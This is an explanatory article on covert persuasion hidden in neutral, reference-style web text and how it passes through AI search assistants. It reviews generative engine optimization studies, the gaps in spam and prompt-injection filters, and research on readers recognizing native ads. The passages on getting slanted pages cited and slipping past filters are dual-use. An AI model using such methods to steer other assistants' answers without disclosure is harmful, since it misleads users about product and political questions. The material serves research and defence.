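# Covert Persuasion in Neutral Language and AI Assistants

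## What is persuasion disguised as neutral reference text?

Covert persuasion is content meant to influence people's opinions or choices on behalf of an interested party while hiding that party's interest. Advertisers have long used articles that look like journalism and reviews that appear to come from customers. A less noticeable form uses the neutral register, the impersonal, even-toned style of encyclopedias and reference works. Such a page describes a product, a company or a political dispute in flat declarative sentences. Most or all of its facts may be correct, and the reader still reaches the conclusion the sponsor wanted.

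Such a page once had to reach readers directly. Now an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may find it first and pass its contents on. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to govern AI search, describes commercial influence inside reviews, forums and "reference-style materials that LLMs [large language models] retrieve as evidence". *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compared the official documentation of the main assistants as of May 2026 and found that those with paid ads label them and keep them visibly apart from the answer. By contrast, someone who plants a slanted page pays the assistant company nothing, and the page's material can appear in the answer itself.

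### How an assistant answers from the web

An assistant can answer from its training, or it can search the web and read the results. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model "can choose to search the web or not" depending on the question. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison went through the instructions that Anthropic gave its Claude 4 models. Under those instructions, the models should give the date of the US Constitution without searching, but make at least two look-ups when asked for reviews of a recent product.

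AI assistants give many answers without searching. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports an audit by Schulte and colleagues in which ChatGPT did not search in 57.8% of runs. The audit used a small Swiss set of questions, so the figure won't apply to everyone's use.

When an assistant searches the web, it usually rewrites the question first. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT turning a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers. Google calls its version "query fan-out". For example, if someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model sends separate searches on herbicides, on removing weeds without chemicals and on preventing them. A page about herbicides can therefore reach someone who didn't ask about them.

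The search returns candidate pages, a ranking step orders them, and the top few, called the retrieved sources, go into the model's context, the text it has available as it writes. A page just below the cutoff contributes nothing, so a small change in the search results can change which sources the model uses. Wen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of questions that differed in wording but not in meaning. For the Gemini models, the two questions in every pair produced different sets of cited sites.

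Then the model writes its answer and attaches citations, which are an imperfect record of the sources it used. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model often consults more sources than it cites, and the help page warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

Martinez writes the chance that an answer cites a particular page as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search happens) × Pr(page retrieved, given search) × Pr(page cited, given retrieval)

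Suppose an assistant searches 60% of the time, 10% of those searches retrieve a given page, and the model cites the page in 40% of the cases where it retrieves it. The page is then cited in 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.024 of answers, or 24 in a thousand. If the owner rewrote the page so well that the model cited it every time it was retrieved, the result would rise to 0.06, the limit set by the search and retrieval rates. Doubling the retrieval rate instead would give 0.048 without any change in how the model treats the text.

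The factors can also work against each other. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of changing or placing web content so that assistants cite or recommend it more. SAGEO Arena, a test bed of about 171,000 documents that Martinez reviews, tested GEO rewrites through the whole sequence, including retrieval. Optimizing only the body text of pages cut their presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. Most GEO experiments skip retrieval and give the model a page directly, so they measure only the last factor.

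Citations are an imperfect measure of which pages influenced a model's answer. The model can use a claim from a page without linking to it, or link to a page that contributed almost nothing.

Preference training partly determines how a model uses the pages it retrieves. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large sample. People, or other models in their place, then compare answers and mark the better ones. A reward model learns to predict those marks, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Written guidelines can steer this process. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, described OpenAI's specification of model behaviour as guidelines for this kind of training, and Anthropic calls its "constitution" for Claude a crucial part of how it trains the model. In the basic procedure, raters judge an answer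 but aren't told who paid for the pages behind it. If they reward measured, well-sourced prose, the assistant learns to write that way, but it would take separate evidence to show whether it also learns to give more weight to other people's text written that way.

### What the filters look for

Web content passes through various filters on its way into an assistant's answer. A filter is any check that removes, flags or discounts content before or while the assistant uses it. Each filter needs a cue, something on the page or about the page that triggers it.

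Search engines' spam rules come earliest. Google's AI answers draw on pages from its ordinary search index, so its ordinary rules matter here, and on 15 May 2026 the company clarified that they cover AI-written responses too. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported that the update added no new rules. Google's list is mostly about mechanical tricks:

- cloaking, where a site shows one page to the search engine and another to visitors
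- hidden text, such as white letters on a white background
- keyword stuffing, which sounds unnatural because it repeats itself
- masses of pages that offer little or nothing to users
- paid links that pass ranking credit to the buyer's site

Advertorials are promotional pages in the form of articles. Google objects to paid articles whose links pass ranking credit, unless the links are tagged as sponsored. This rule applies only to the links, so the text can be as one-sided as the sponsor likes.

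Google defines spam partly by purpose, and the definition now includes attempts to manipulate AI responses. A planted reference entry could well fall under that, but its purpose isn't visible on the page. Google comes closest to a disclosure test in one of its examples of sites that lend their reputation to outsiders. In it, a business publication hosts an unsigned article that links to a marketplace for CBD oil (a cannabis extract) without disclosing that the article is commercial. Google says it would probably act, but the article also duplicates the marketplace's own text and belongs to no section of the publication, so the missing disclosure is only one of several cues.

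Other checks screen for hidden instructions, or prompt injection, by looking for commands addressed to the model, such as text in a web page telling it to recommend a certain brand. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) directs Claude to treat instructions in search results as information that it need not obey. Safety classifiers, which are models that sort text by type of harm, respond to subject matter such as weapons or self-harm.

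The remaining safeguard is the model's own trained wariness. The constitution asks for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites", which requires some sign that the content is low quality. A pushy tone or a "Sponsored" tag might be such a sign, and Qiu and Mei cite evidence that AI shopping agents already penalize items with the tag. Developers can also bypass the model's judgement with lists of permitted and blocked sites. One sample in OpenAI's documentation, for a medical question, permits the World Health Organization and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Because such a list filters by address alone, blocking Wikipedia would exclude its honest entries along with any planted ones.

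The filters above would not catch a true, calm, one-sided paragraph on an ordinary-looking site, because it has a harmless subject and contains no invisible text, repetition, commands to the model or sales pitch. Wen and colleagues argue that defences for AI search mainly target errors and safety failures, whereas commercial optimization often works through "accurate, policy-compliant content". Similarly, Qiu and Mei find that most metrics researchers use to grade answers detect distorted facts but not missing alternatives.

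Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotional text could penalise small publishers who are legitimately describing what they sell.

### One product, three descriptions

An invented example shows the difference. The Velmar is a jug that filters tap water. In a laboratory test commissioned by its manufacturer, it removed 97% of the lead and 40% of the nitrate. Replacement cartridges cost €180 a year. A consumer group that tried nine jugs ranked the Velmar sixth, behind cheaper ones that removed just as much lead.

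The manufacturer first buys a plain advertisement, with superlatives, a discount and a button to order. It then pays for a labelled advertorial. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of advertorials that readers reach through ads on news sites, explains that they copy the look and tone of news articles and readers can easily overlook the label, if there is one. The advertorial for the Velmar tells the story of a family in an old house with lead pipes. The word "Sponsored" appears above the headline.

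The third version is a short, unlabeled reference entry. It identifies the Velmar as a filter jug, names the maker, gives the lead figure, and states that boiling water does not remove lead.

| | Advertisement | Labelled advertorial | Reference entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 97% of lead | stated | stated | stated |
| Who commissioned the test | missing | missing | missing |
| Nitrate result, running cost, sixth place | missing | missing | missing |
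| What the jug is compared with | "ordinary" jugs | the family's old tap water | boiling |
| Tone | excited | chatty | flat |
| Sign that the maker paid | obvious from the form | the label | none |

Every sentence in the reference entry is true. The slant comes from its framing, which is the writer's choice of what to emphasize, what to omit and how to word the facts. The entry reports the one measurement on which the jug does well and omits the nitrate result, the running cost and the consumer group's ranking. It compares the jug with boiling, which fails at this job, although a buyer needs a comparison with the cheaper jugs. It attributes the 97% to "laboratory testing" without saying whose testing it was.

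All three versions leave out the same things, including the cheaper jugs, but the reference entry also removes the warning. A person who sees a discount and an order button knows to check elsewhere, and a filter can detect those features.

### What it is not

Persuasion disguised as neutral reference text differs from plain falsehood. If the maker had invented the 97% figure, a fact-checker could in principle expose it, but the figure is true, so checking only confirms it. This kind of persuasion also differs from hidden instructions, which are meant to command the model, whereas the Velmar entry only gives it evidence. Real campaigns can combine all three.

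Honest search optimization is harder to separate from disguised persuasion because it uses much the same means. Google's guide for site owners recommends clear organisation, first-hand knowledge and pages that its software can read, and nobody is deceived when a jug maker follows that advice on its own website. Wen and colleagues distinguish benign from malicious optimizers by truthfulness. Benign ones clarify facts and add legitimate citations, while malicious ones fabricate statistics and endorsements or plant commands. The Velmar entry looks benign by that standard, so truthfulness can't be the only test, and the same paper treats undisclosed commercial influence as a risk in its own right.

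Martinez's four tests work better. They check whether the facts and their qualifications stay true, whether the evidence is verifiable, whether the text informs readers without giving the model hidden commands, and whether it discloses commercial intent and represents competitors fairly. The Velmar entry passes the tests for evidence and hidden commands, and it passes the test for facts if one is lenient about the missing qualifications. It clearly fails the test for disclosure.

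Disclosure, though, can't be judged from the text alone. It also takes provenance, which is information about who produced a text, who paid for it and how it was published. *CHASM* (2026), a study of hidden advertising on Chinese social media, sets two criteria for a covert advertisement: the author intends to promote a product or paid service for direct financial gain from the brand, and deliberately disguises the post as regular content. Political persuasion needs a broader definition of gain, but the same two-part test applies. *CHASM* describes its criteria as subjective, because ordinary customers also praise products. A happy Velmar owner who had never heard of the nitrate result might write the identical entry, and it would not be covert persuasion.

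### Four questions to test

Asking whether a neutral style gets persuasion past an assistant runs together several things that can each succeed or fail separately.

1. Does the search step retrieve the page? Researchers can publish matched versions of a text and count how often each one turns up. Style may matter little here. What matters is whether the page answers the query and where it ranks.
2. Does the page pass the filters? This takes the same filter and all three Velmar texts, and a comparison of how many get through.
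3. Does the model prefer the page to rival sources? The experimenter puts it in the context beside a page that disagrees, keeps the facts and the order fixed, and changes only the tone. The share of answers that side with a document in such pairings is its win-rate.
4. Does the reader lose sight of the page's origin? Here the subjects are people, who read the assistant's answer and then say where they think the claim about lead came from.

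If a reference entry influences the model more than an advertisement with identical facts, in the same position and with no filter involved, then the neutral style itself affects the model. If the advertisement does equally well whenever a filter lets it through, the neutral style only helps text get past the filter. If either version has more influence once it matches the wording of the question, or once it appears on five sites instead of one, the cause is relevance or repetition. Readers can still be misled even when the model treats every style alike, because an assistant that restates the advertisement in its own even tone removes the discount, exclamation marks and order button that would have helped them recognize it as an advertisement.

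## How often do people notice advertising written as editorial content?

Most people who read a labelled advertorial on a news site don't realize it is advertising. In three American experiments, between 7% and 17% of readers identified it. Some other studies report rates above 80%, but their participants answered an easier question.

### Persuasion knowledge

Most of this research starts from Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). Over the years people learn how sellers work, for instance that a "last chance" offer tends to come back next week. The model describes how people use this "persuasion knowledge" to cope with attempts to influence them. Readers first have to recognize the attempt, and recognizing it changes what the text means to them. A reader who sees that an article about lead in tap water is a jug maker's case for its jug can weigh it as one. If the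 jug maker hides its part in the article, the reader has no reason to read it that way.

Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) note in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* that coping with a message includes analysing and interpreting it, and someone who does so may still decide to buy the jug. Even so, researchers generally expect people to resist sponsored content once they recognize it.

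Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether customers infer an ulterior motive in a salesperson depends on how easily a selling motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the customer has to spare. The invented reference entry for the Velmar water jug would be unlikely to raise suspicion on either count, because nothing in it brings a sale to mind and someone skimming it for one figure about lead isn't thinking much about who wrote it.

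### Where the label sits and what it says

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* reports two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016). In the first, 242 people read two online stories, one of them an ad that quoted an executive of a made-up company. The ad came in twelve versions, with a label at the top, middle or bottom of the page that read "advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" or "presented by". Only 17 people, or 7%, identified it as advertising. Readers were seven times as likely to do so when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used the vaguer terms, but that ratio is based on very few people, about 15 compared with 2 if the groups were the same size.

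In the other experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes. 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle, and 60% when it was at the bottom. Yet only 17% identified the articles as advertising, so many people must have looked at the label without realizing that the article was an ad. Wojdynski and Evans found that readers were more likely to recognize the advertising when the label was in the middle or at the bottom, and that visual attention accounted for the effect of position.

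The eye-tracking study *Where readers look, and what they miss* found that most people who open a story online never look above the start of the text or the main image. This is a problem for publishers and regulators, because the top is the obvious place for an advertising label. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, recommended putting labels there in print.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, ran a larger test on a representative sample of 800 US adults and found that 9% of those who saw a native ad recognized it as advertising. The ad was a real 515-word piece for Bank of America about Americans' fondness for banking by phone, shown on a page from Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Liberals got the Times and conservatives the Journal, to avoid hostile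 reactions to the paper itself. A comparison group saw the same text with a reporter's byline and an ordinary display ad.

| Feature of the label | Readers who recognized the ad |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the named sponsor | 12.0% |
| Small, light grey type | 5.5% |
| Large type on a red background | 11.0% |
| No logo | 6.6% |
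| Sponsor's logo | 10.5% |

Even with the most explicit label wording, 88% of readers did not notice that the article was advertising. The difference a logo made was not statistically significant. In *The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles*, an experiment with 343 people, a logo did help more people recognize the advertising, but it also led more people to mistake the label for a separate display ad.

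Younger and better-educated readers were more likely to notice the advertising in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment. In *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, Amazeen and Muddiman found that a warning beforehand also made recognition more likely.

The labels that publishers use are often vague. *Sponsorship Disclosures of Native Advertising*, an audit of 83 native ads on major media sites, found a variety of ambiguous terms, some of which the outlets had coined themselves.

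### Why some studies report much higher rates

Amazeen and Wojdynski used a demanding test of whether people recognized the article as advertising. They first asked participants whether the page contained any advertising, and 48% said yes. They then asked where it was and why it seemed like advertising, and counted only people who mentioned the article or the page as a whole, which gave a recognition rate of 9%. They acknowledge that some participants may have taken "advertising" to mean display ads, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

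Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, asked a yes/no question instead. They showed 3,149 Taiwanese high-school students a post about friends sharing alcohol-free Heineken at a birthday party and asked whether it was an ad. When the post opened by naming its sponsor and ended with hashtags such as "#Ad", 80% said yes. With the hashtags alone, 69% did. But 65% said yes when the post had no disclosure, so the full disclosure added only 15 percentage points. The can of beer in the middle of the photo may have given the post away, or the question itself may have led students to suspect an ad.

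Another study of teenagers suggests that the results depend heavily on the question, because many people who are asked whether something is an ad will say yes on suspicion. In *Adolescents' perceptions of the credibility of informational content on fitness*, 82% of boys and 85% of girls who saw a native ad called the content an ad, but 36% of boys and 47% of girls said the same of a text with no ad in it.

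In *Native Advertising and Endorsement*, Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky showed nearly 600 consumers an advertorial on a blog and asked who had written it. Of these, 27% thought a reporter or editor had, far fewer than the 91% who failed to recognize the Bank of America ad. One possible explanation for the gap is that many readers form no view of where a text comes from, rather than firmly believing it is journalism. That would fit the recall figures, since only 27% of the people who read the ad on a Vox page could pick Vox from a list of five outlets, and about half said they didn't remember.

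### What happens when people do notice

Eisend and colleagues pooled 61 papers that compared sponsored content with and without a disclosure. They expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, disclosure increased recognition of the advertising (0.255) more than it reduced credibility (−0.132) or worsened people's attitude to the brand (−0.108). The researchers found no reliable effect on intentions such as buying the product.

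Here too, disclosures that contained the word "advertising" correlated more strongly with recognition (0.418) than those that didn't (0.204). Using the word didn't reduce credibility, although only six measurements support that. Late disclosure did reduce it, with a correlation of −0.423 when the disclosure came after the content and −0.014 otherwise, perhaps because people feel tricked when they find out at the end.

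Eisend and colleagues also separated recognizing an ad from understanding that it is meant to persuade. In their statistical model, recognizing the ad mainly improved people's memory of the brand, while understanding its persuasive intent lowered their opinion of the brand.

Publishers can also lose trust when readers recognize an ad. Amazeen and Wojdynski had readers rate the publisher's credibility on a seven-point scale. Those who recognized the ad rated the publisher 3.93 on average, compared with 4.46 among those who missed it and 4.39 among those who saw the bylined article with a display ad. Amazeen and Muddiman had found more damage to attitudes towards online publishers than towards established newspapers, but Amazeen and Wojdynski found no such difference in their later experiment.

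These comparisons are limited because the researchers could randomly assign labels but not who noticed them. Fewer than 70 people did, and they were younger and better educated than the rest, so they may already have judged publishers more harshly. They also felt warmer towards journalism in general, rating it 60 on a 100-point scale, compared with 51 among those who missed the ad. Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who can spot fake journalism appreciate real journalism more, but it could equally be that people who like journalism read it more carefully.

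Recognizing an ad doesn't always stop people from being persuaded by it. In a 2025 experiment led by Amazeen, more than a thousand people saw an ExxonMobil native ad, "The Future of Energy", in a simulated social media feed. The ad, which had appeared on the New York Times website from 2018, described the company's investment in fuel made from algae but left out that the production target was only 0.2% of the company's refining capacity. According to Alison Gold's account for Boston University, the line "Paid Post by ExxonMobil" made people more than twice as likely to recognize it as an ad. Yet those who saw the line were just as likely as the others to agree that companies like ExxonMobil "are investing heavily in becoming more environmentally friendly".

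A fictitious post in which the UN secretary-general gave a general warning about misleading content did much more to reduce agreement with the ad's claims. Readers could not learn about the 0.2% from the sponsor's name alone. They may not even see the name, since Gold notes that disclosures disappear more often than not when people share native ads on social media.

A label can also help an advertiser by making the advertiser seem transparent. *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* (2023), an experiment with 133 people, tested this effect against the more familiar one, in which a label puts readers on guard. Disclosure reduced persuasion among readers whose persuasion knowledge it activated, but the experiment treats perceived transparency as a separate mechanism that increases persuasion.

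### Does a plainer style make advertising harder to spot?

Most of these experiments change the label but keep the text fixed, so they don't show how the wording affects whether people notice the advertising. *The Impact of Consumers' Dynamic Browsing Modes*, a paper on native ads in online feeds, notes that researchers know less about the content of such ads than about their visual design.

The closest evidence comes from *To disguise or to disclose?*, an online study of 290 readers that looked at both the disclosure and how prominent the brand was in the text. Readers who noticed the disclosure were more aware that they were reading advertising, but they didn't judge it more harshly. A prominent brand didn't make readers more aware that the text was advertising, but it did increase distrust and other critical feelings, which researchers call attitudinal persuasion knowledge. So the text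 itself can make people wary even if they don't identify it as an ad.

Good writing may reduce the harm that brand content does to a source's credibility. *The Impact of Consumers' Dynamic Browsing Modes* describes an earlier study in which brand content hurt credibility only when the editorial quality was low. Appearance also matters. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky found that 60% of people took a spokesperson for a medical expert when the background showed blue products, compared with 23% when it was white.

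People on social media seem to react to very slight signs of advertising. In *Blending in or standing out?*, Hübner, Thalmann and Henseler (2025) had 152 people look through mock Instagram feeds, and described a "native ad blindness" in which people scan quickly and sort posts by minimal cues.

These findings make it plausible that a flat, informative text would arouse less suspicion than a pushy one. But none of the experiments properly tested this by giving one group an excited text and another a flat one with the same facts and label. The brand result also gives some reason for doubt, because a reference entry about the Velmar has to name it repeatedly, however dull the prose.

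### What might carry over to a language model

A person who opens a web page sees the layout, the masthead and perhaps a label in a coloured box, and may know the outlet's reputation. A model often receives only text that software has extracted from the page, which leaves out the typeface and colours and may leave out the label.

A model could be better or worse than people at noticing advertising, depending on whether the label is kept when the page's text is extracted. People often miss a label because they never look at it. If the words "paid advertisement" are extracted, they are in the model's context regardless of their position or size on the page. If they are not, the model has to rely on the wording of the text and whatever it can infer from the web address.

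The human research therefore suggests that neutral language helps covert persuasion mainly by removing the signs that would give it away, and does not itself increase trust. If this hypothesis is right, a model told that the manufacturer paid for both the Velmar advertisement and the reference entry should discount the two equally. The ExxonMobil experiment gives a reason to measure this discount separately from whether the model recognizes the ad, since a model might also identify an ad correctly and still repeat its claims.

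## Do language models give more weight to text that sounds neutral?

Language models give little extra weight to text that sounds neutral, as far as anyone has measured. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran the first large test in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They rewrote web texts to sound more objective and found that the models' answers agreed with the texts no more often than before, and in some cases less often. Experiments on newer models have since found a modest preference for neutral over promotional wording, but whether a text answers the question or comes first in the list of sources has a much larger effect.

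### A test with contested questions

Wan and colleagues studied which evidence influences a model's answer when its sources disagree. They had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer or whether employers value online degrees less. They searched Google for pages on both sides and took from each page the passage that best matched the question, about 365 words on average. The version of the resulting dataset, ConflictingQA, used for LLaMA-2 has 238 questions and 2,208 passages. The models received only the text of each passage, without the web address, date or page heading, so they couldn't rely on a publisher's name.

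In each trial a model read one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and had to answer in one word using only those two texts. For a paragraph p_yes that supports "yes" on question q, the win-rate, or share of contests won, is:

WR(p_yes, q) = average, over all p in P(q, no), of 1[f(p_yes, p, q) = yes]

Here P(q, no) is the set of paragraphs that support "no", f is the model's answer, and 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose a paragraph linking aspartame to cancer is paired with each of five opposing paragraphs. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour the paragraph in one position, so there are ten trials. If the model answers "yes" in seven of them, the win-rate is 0.7.

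They tested LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5, WizardLM v1.2, GPT-4 and Claude v1 Instant, all long out of date.

In the first analysis, a paragraph's readability and range of vocabulary did not correlate with its win-rate. Positive sentiment and predictable wording correlated weakly, by amounts that differed between models. Win-rate correlated strongly with how closely the paragraph matched the question in meaning, as scored by a separate model built for search. GPT-4 was the exception, but its figures rest on only 38 paragraphs, compared with at least 242 for each of the other models, so it is hard to say whether it really behaved differently.

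Correlations like these can mislead, since a page that matches the question well may be better in other ways too. So the researchers also edited the paragraphs on the "yes" side and measured the change. Three edits changed the style, making the text more objective, more confident or more technical. Three others added scientific references, background information or an author's contact details. Another four tied the text more closely to the question or made its answer clearer. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" at the end, which should make no difference.

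The style edits, including the objective rewrite, either had no effect on win-rates or lowered them compared with the control. The relevance edits raised win-rates substantially, although some of them changed very little of the text. Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that affect how credible people find a website.

However, the objective rewrite changed the content as well as the tone. In one example from Wan and colleagues, a chatty article says a landline is "probably more secure than a cell phone" and tells readers to use theirs to check strange requests. The objective version says landlines "may offer more secure communication" and drops the advice. Regardless of tone, the second text gives a model less basis for choosing between "yes" and "no". So the experiment doesn't show that models give less weight to neutral prose. But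 if neutral prose had a large advantage, the results should have shown some of it, and they showed none.

### Three claims about tone

"Neutral text does better" can mean different things, and the studies often run them together.

- Neutral tone earns extra trust. The model gives a neutral text more weight than an ordinary text with the same facts.
- Promotional tone costs trust. The model marks down anything that sounds like selling, and neutral text merely escapes the penalty.
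- Tone hardly matters. What counts is the content, how well it fits the question, and where it stands among the sources.

Covert persuasion gains more from a neutral tone if models trust neutral text more than ordinary text, rather than only trusting promotional text less. In the first case, the maker of the Velmar water jug could outweigh an honest, ordinary customer review just by writing like an encyclopedia. In the second, writing that way would only give the maker's text the same weight as the review.

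Distinguishing extra trust in neutral text from a penalty for promotional text requires promotional, ordinary and neutral versions of one text, all with identical facts. None of the studies in this section has all three. Wan and colleagues compared objective versions with ordinary web pages, so their experiment provides evidence about extra trust but little about a penalty for promotion.

Another problem is that people cite several studies of "authoritative" style as if they had tested neutral style. An encyclopedia sounds both authoritative and neutral, but a dentist who recommends a toothpaste sounds authoritative without being neutral.

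### The "authoritative" rewrite

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named generative engine optimization, tried nine ways of rewriting a page. One of them, "Authoritative", makes the style "more persuasive and authoritative". The sample text plainly states that the Jacksonville Jaguars have never appeared in the Super Bowl but have won four divisional titles. The rewritten version sounds promotional rather than neutral. It begins "It is important to note that" and calls the titles "a testament to their prowess and determination".

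In this hand-picked example the page's visibility rose by 89%, but the average gain was much smaller. For each of 1,000 test questions, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote answers from the top five Google results, one of which the researchers had rewritten. They measured visibility as the share of the answer's words that cited the page, giving earlier sentences more weight. Unedited pages averaged 19.3% and pages rewritten to sound authoritative averaged 21.3%, which Aggarwal and colleagues describe as no significant improvement. Pages with added quotations averaged 27.2%. The authoritative style did best on debate questions, where the researchers had expected it to help.

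GPT-3.5 evidently didn't penalize the boastful style, since the share rose slightly. But even that small gain may not come from persuasion, because the language model that does the rewriting also tidies the prose. Rewriting the text only to make it more fluent raised the share to 24.7%, more than the persuasive rewrite did.

The same pattern appears in Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, who repeated the rewrites with a Gemini 2.5 model writing the answers. This table gives the combined visibility score for each set of questions:

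| Version of the page | Shopping questions | General questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.3 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Authoritative | 19.8 | 22.1 | 23.9 |
| More fluent | 23.0 | 23.7 | 27.8 |

Both studies measure how much of an answer draws on a page, which isn't quite the same as how much the model favors the page. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) argue in *C-SEO Bench* that word counts exaggerate the benefit, so they instead measured how early the answer cites the page. They used about 1,900 queries across three shopping domains (retail products, video games and books) and three question-answering domains (web searches, news and debates).

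With GPT-4o-mini, three of 54 combinations of method and domain showed a statistically significant improvement, and none involved the authoritative style. All three were in shopping, and they came from either a summary placed at the top of the page or a combination of all the other rewrites. The authoritative rewrite moved a page up by 0.11 places for retail products, down by 0.04 for news, and up by 0.01 for debate questions, where Aggarwal and colleagues had seen it do best. By comparison, putting the unedited page first in the model's context moved it up by 2.77 places for retail products and 1.54 for debates.

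No rewrite significantly improved a page's ranking with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In retail, pages dropped an average of 0.53 places after the authoritative rewrite. This probably wasn't a penalty for persuasion, because pages dropped after all ten rewrites, and simplifying the language led to a similar drop (0.43 places). Puerto and colleagues also used a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for improvements, so their study can't establish that any style harms a page's ranking.

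*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and Korkotashvili, 2025) found much the same in online shopping. According to Martinez, ten of the fifteen rewriting recipes it started with had no effect or a negative one. An algorithm then improved the recipes step by step, and recipes that began with different styles ended up alike. If tone were what made the recipes work, the starting style would probably have mattered more.

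### What AutoGEO's rules say about neutral wording

The seemingly strongest evidence that language models prefer neutral text is in the appendix of Wu and colleagues' study. Their system, AutoGEO, is designed to identify which features of a page lead a model to use it and to write them as rules.

For each question, a model writes an answer from five documents. AutoGEO picks the two documents whose visibility in the answer differs most, shows a Gemini model which one was more visible, and prompts it to explain why. Further steps condense thousands of these explanations into short insights, merge overlapping ones, and remove anything specific to one question.

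The rules for all three models that wrote answers to research questions include one labelled "Neutral Tone". Gemini's version reads: "Maintain a neutral, objective tone, avoiding promotional language, personal opinions, and bias." The GPT version puts factual information ahead of "subjective opinions or biased language", and the Claude version calls for keeping facts and opinions apart. GPT also has a separate rule favouring a "purely informational purpose". Gemini's shopping rules also discourage "promotional bias". The rules for the third set of questions, general ones collected by Aggarwal and colleagues, include none about neutral tone, although one excludes promotional content and another calls for a balanced view of debatable topics.

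This is suggestive, especially because tone came up in Gemini's output even though the instruction to the explaining model didn't list it. The instruction did list other things to look for, including completeness, structure and accuracy.

Still, these rules are one model's after-the-fact account of another model's choices, and such accounts may be unreliable. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of single paragraphs from one to five, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won the contests. A model that is given the winner can always produce a respectable reason for the choice, such as that the document was more objective.

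The paired web pages also differ in many ways besides tone. A page full of sales talk may go off topic or make its facts hard to find among menus and advertisements, and AutoGEO has other rules against both.

The answering models also received an instruction to write in an "unbiased and journalistic tone". A source already written in that tone is easier to reuse, so it may supply more of the answer's words even if the model treats it as no more credible than the others.

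Wu and colleagues tested the rules one at a time with Gemini and report that every rule increased visibility. But they also invited the rewriting model to use "any other effective techniques", so a page rewritten under the neutrality rule may have gained visibility from another technique. The test also can't separate the first two claims, because the rule favors neutral tone and forbids promotional language in the same sentence.

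### Neutral against promotional text with the same facts

*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) comes closest to a clean comparison. The researchers, who work at the software company Sprinklr, took 100 product reviews, replaced the brand names with invented ones, and had GPT-4o produce pairs of texts that differed in one factor and matched in facts, prices and length. They then gave a model both texts as if a web search had found them, and recorded which one it cited first. About 86% of the answers cited only one address, so the first citation was usually the only one.

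The study tested 18 factors on six models. Most factors had 80 pairs of texts, with three phrasings of each question, both orders of the texts and five repetitions. Each of these factors therefore took 80 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 2,400 trials per model. There were 252,000 trials across all factors and models.

Each result is an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means that both versions win equally often. At 2, the first-named version wins two contests for every one it loses, or 67% of them. At 1.31, the lowest ratio for neutral text, it wins 57%.

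| Model | Neutral over promotional | Confident over hedged | First over second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.45* | 599 | over 10,000* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 362* | 754 | over 10,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.02 | 10.6 | over 10,000 |
| GPT-5 | 1.31 | 2.67* | 2,002 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.81 | 5.44 | 1,795 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.08* | 4.75 | over 10,000 |

An asterisk marks a figure for which the fitting software gave a warning. The 362 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of these, so it suggests only that Claude preferred the neutral texts.

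Vishwakarma and colleagues class promotional tone among the factors without a consistent effect, because it reached statistical significance in no more than three of the six models. That is fair but perhaps a little too dismissive, since all six models leaned toward neutral wording. If tone made no difference and the models were independent, all six would lean the same way about 3% of the time. The models aren't independent, because they were all given the same texts, so the true figure must be higher. A weak preference for neutral over promotional wording still seems more likely than none.

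This experiment can't show whether the models favored the neutral texts or penalized the promotional ones. A penalty seems more likely, because the promotional versions had an "excessively enthusiastic or sales-focused tone". It would also be consistent with the earlier result from Wan and colleagues, who saw no benefit from making ordinary pages more objective. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so this connection between their results is a guess.

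Hedging had a much larger effect than sales talk, and neutral text isn't always cautious. Reference works mostly don't hedge. The Velmar entry's claim that the jug removes 97% of the lead is unqualified, so on this evidence the entry would benefit from its confident wording as well as its lack of superlatives. An honest reviewer who wrote that the jug "may" remove most of the lead, depending on the water, would be at a disadvantage.

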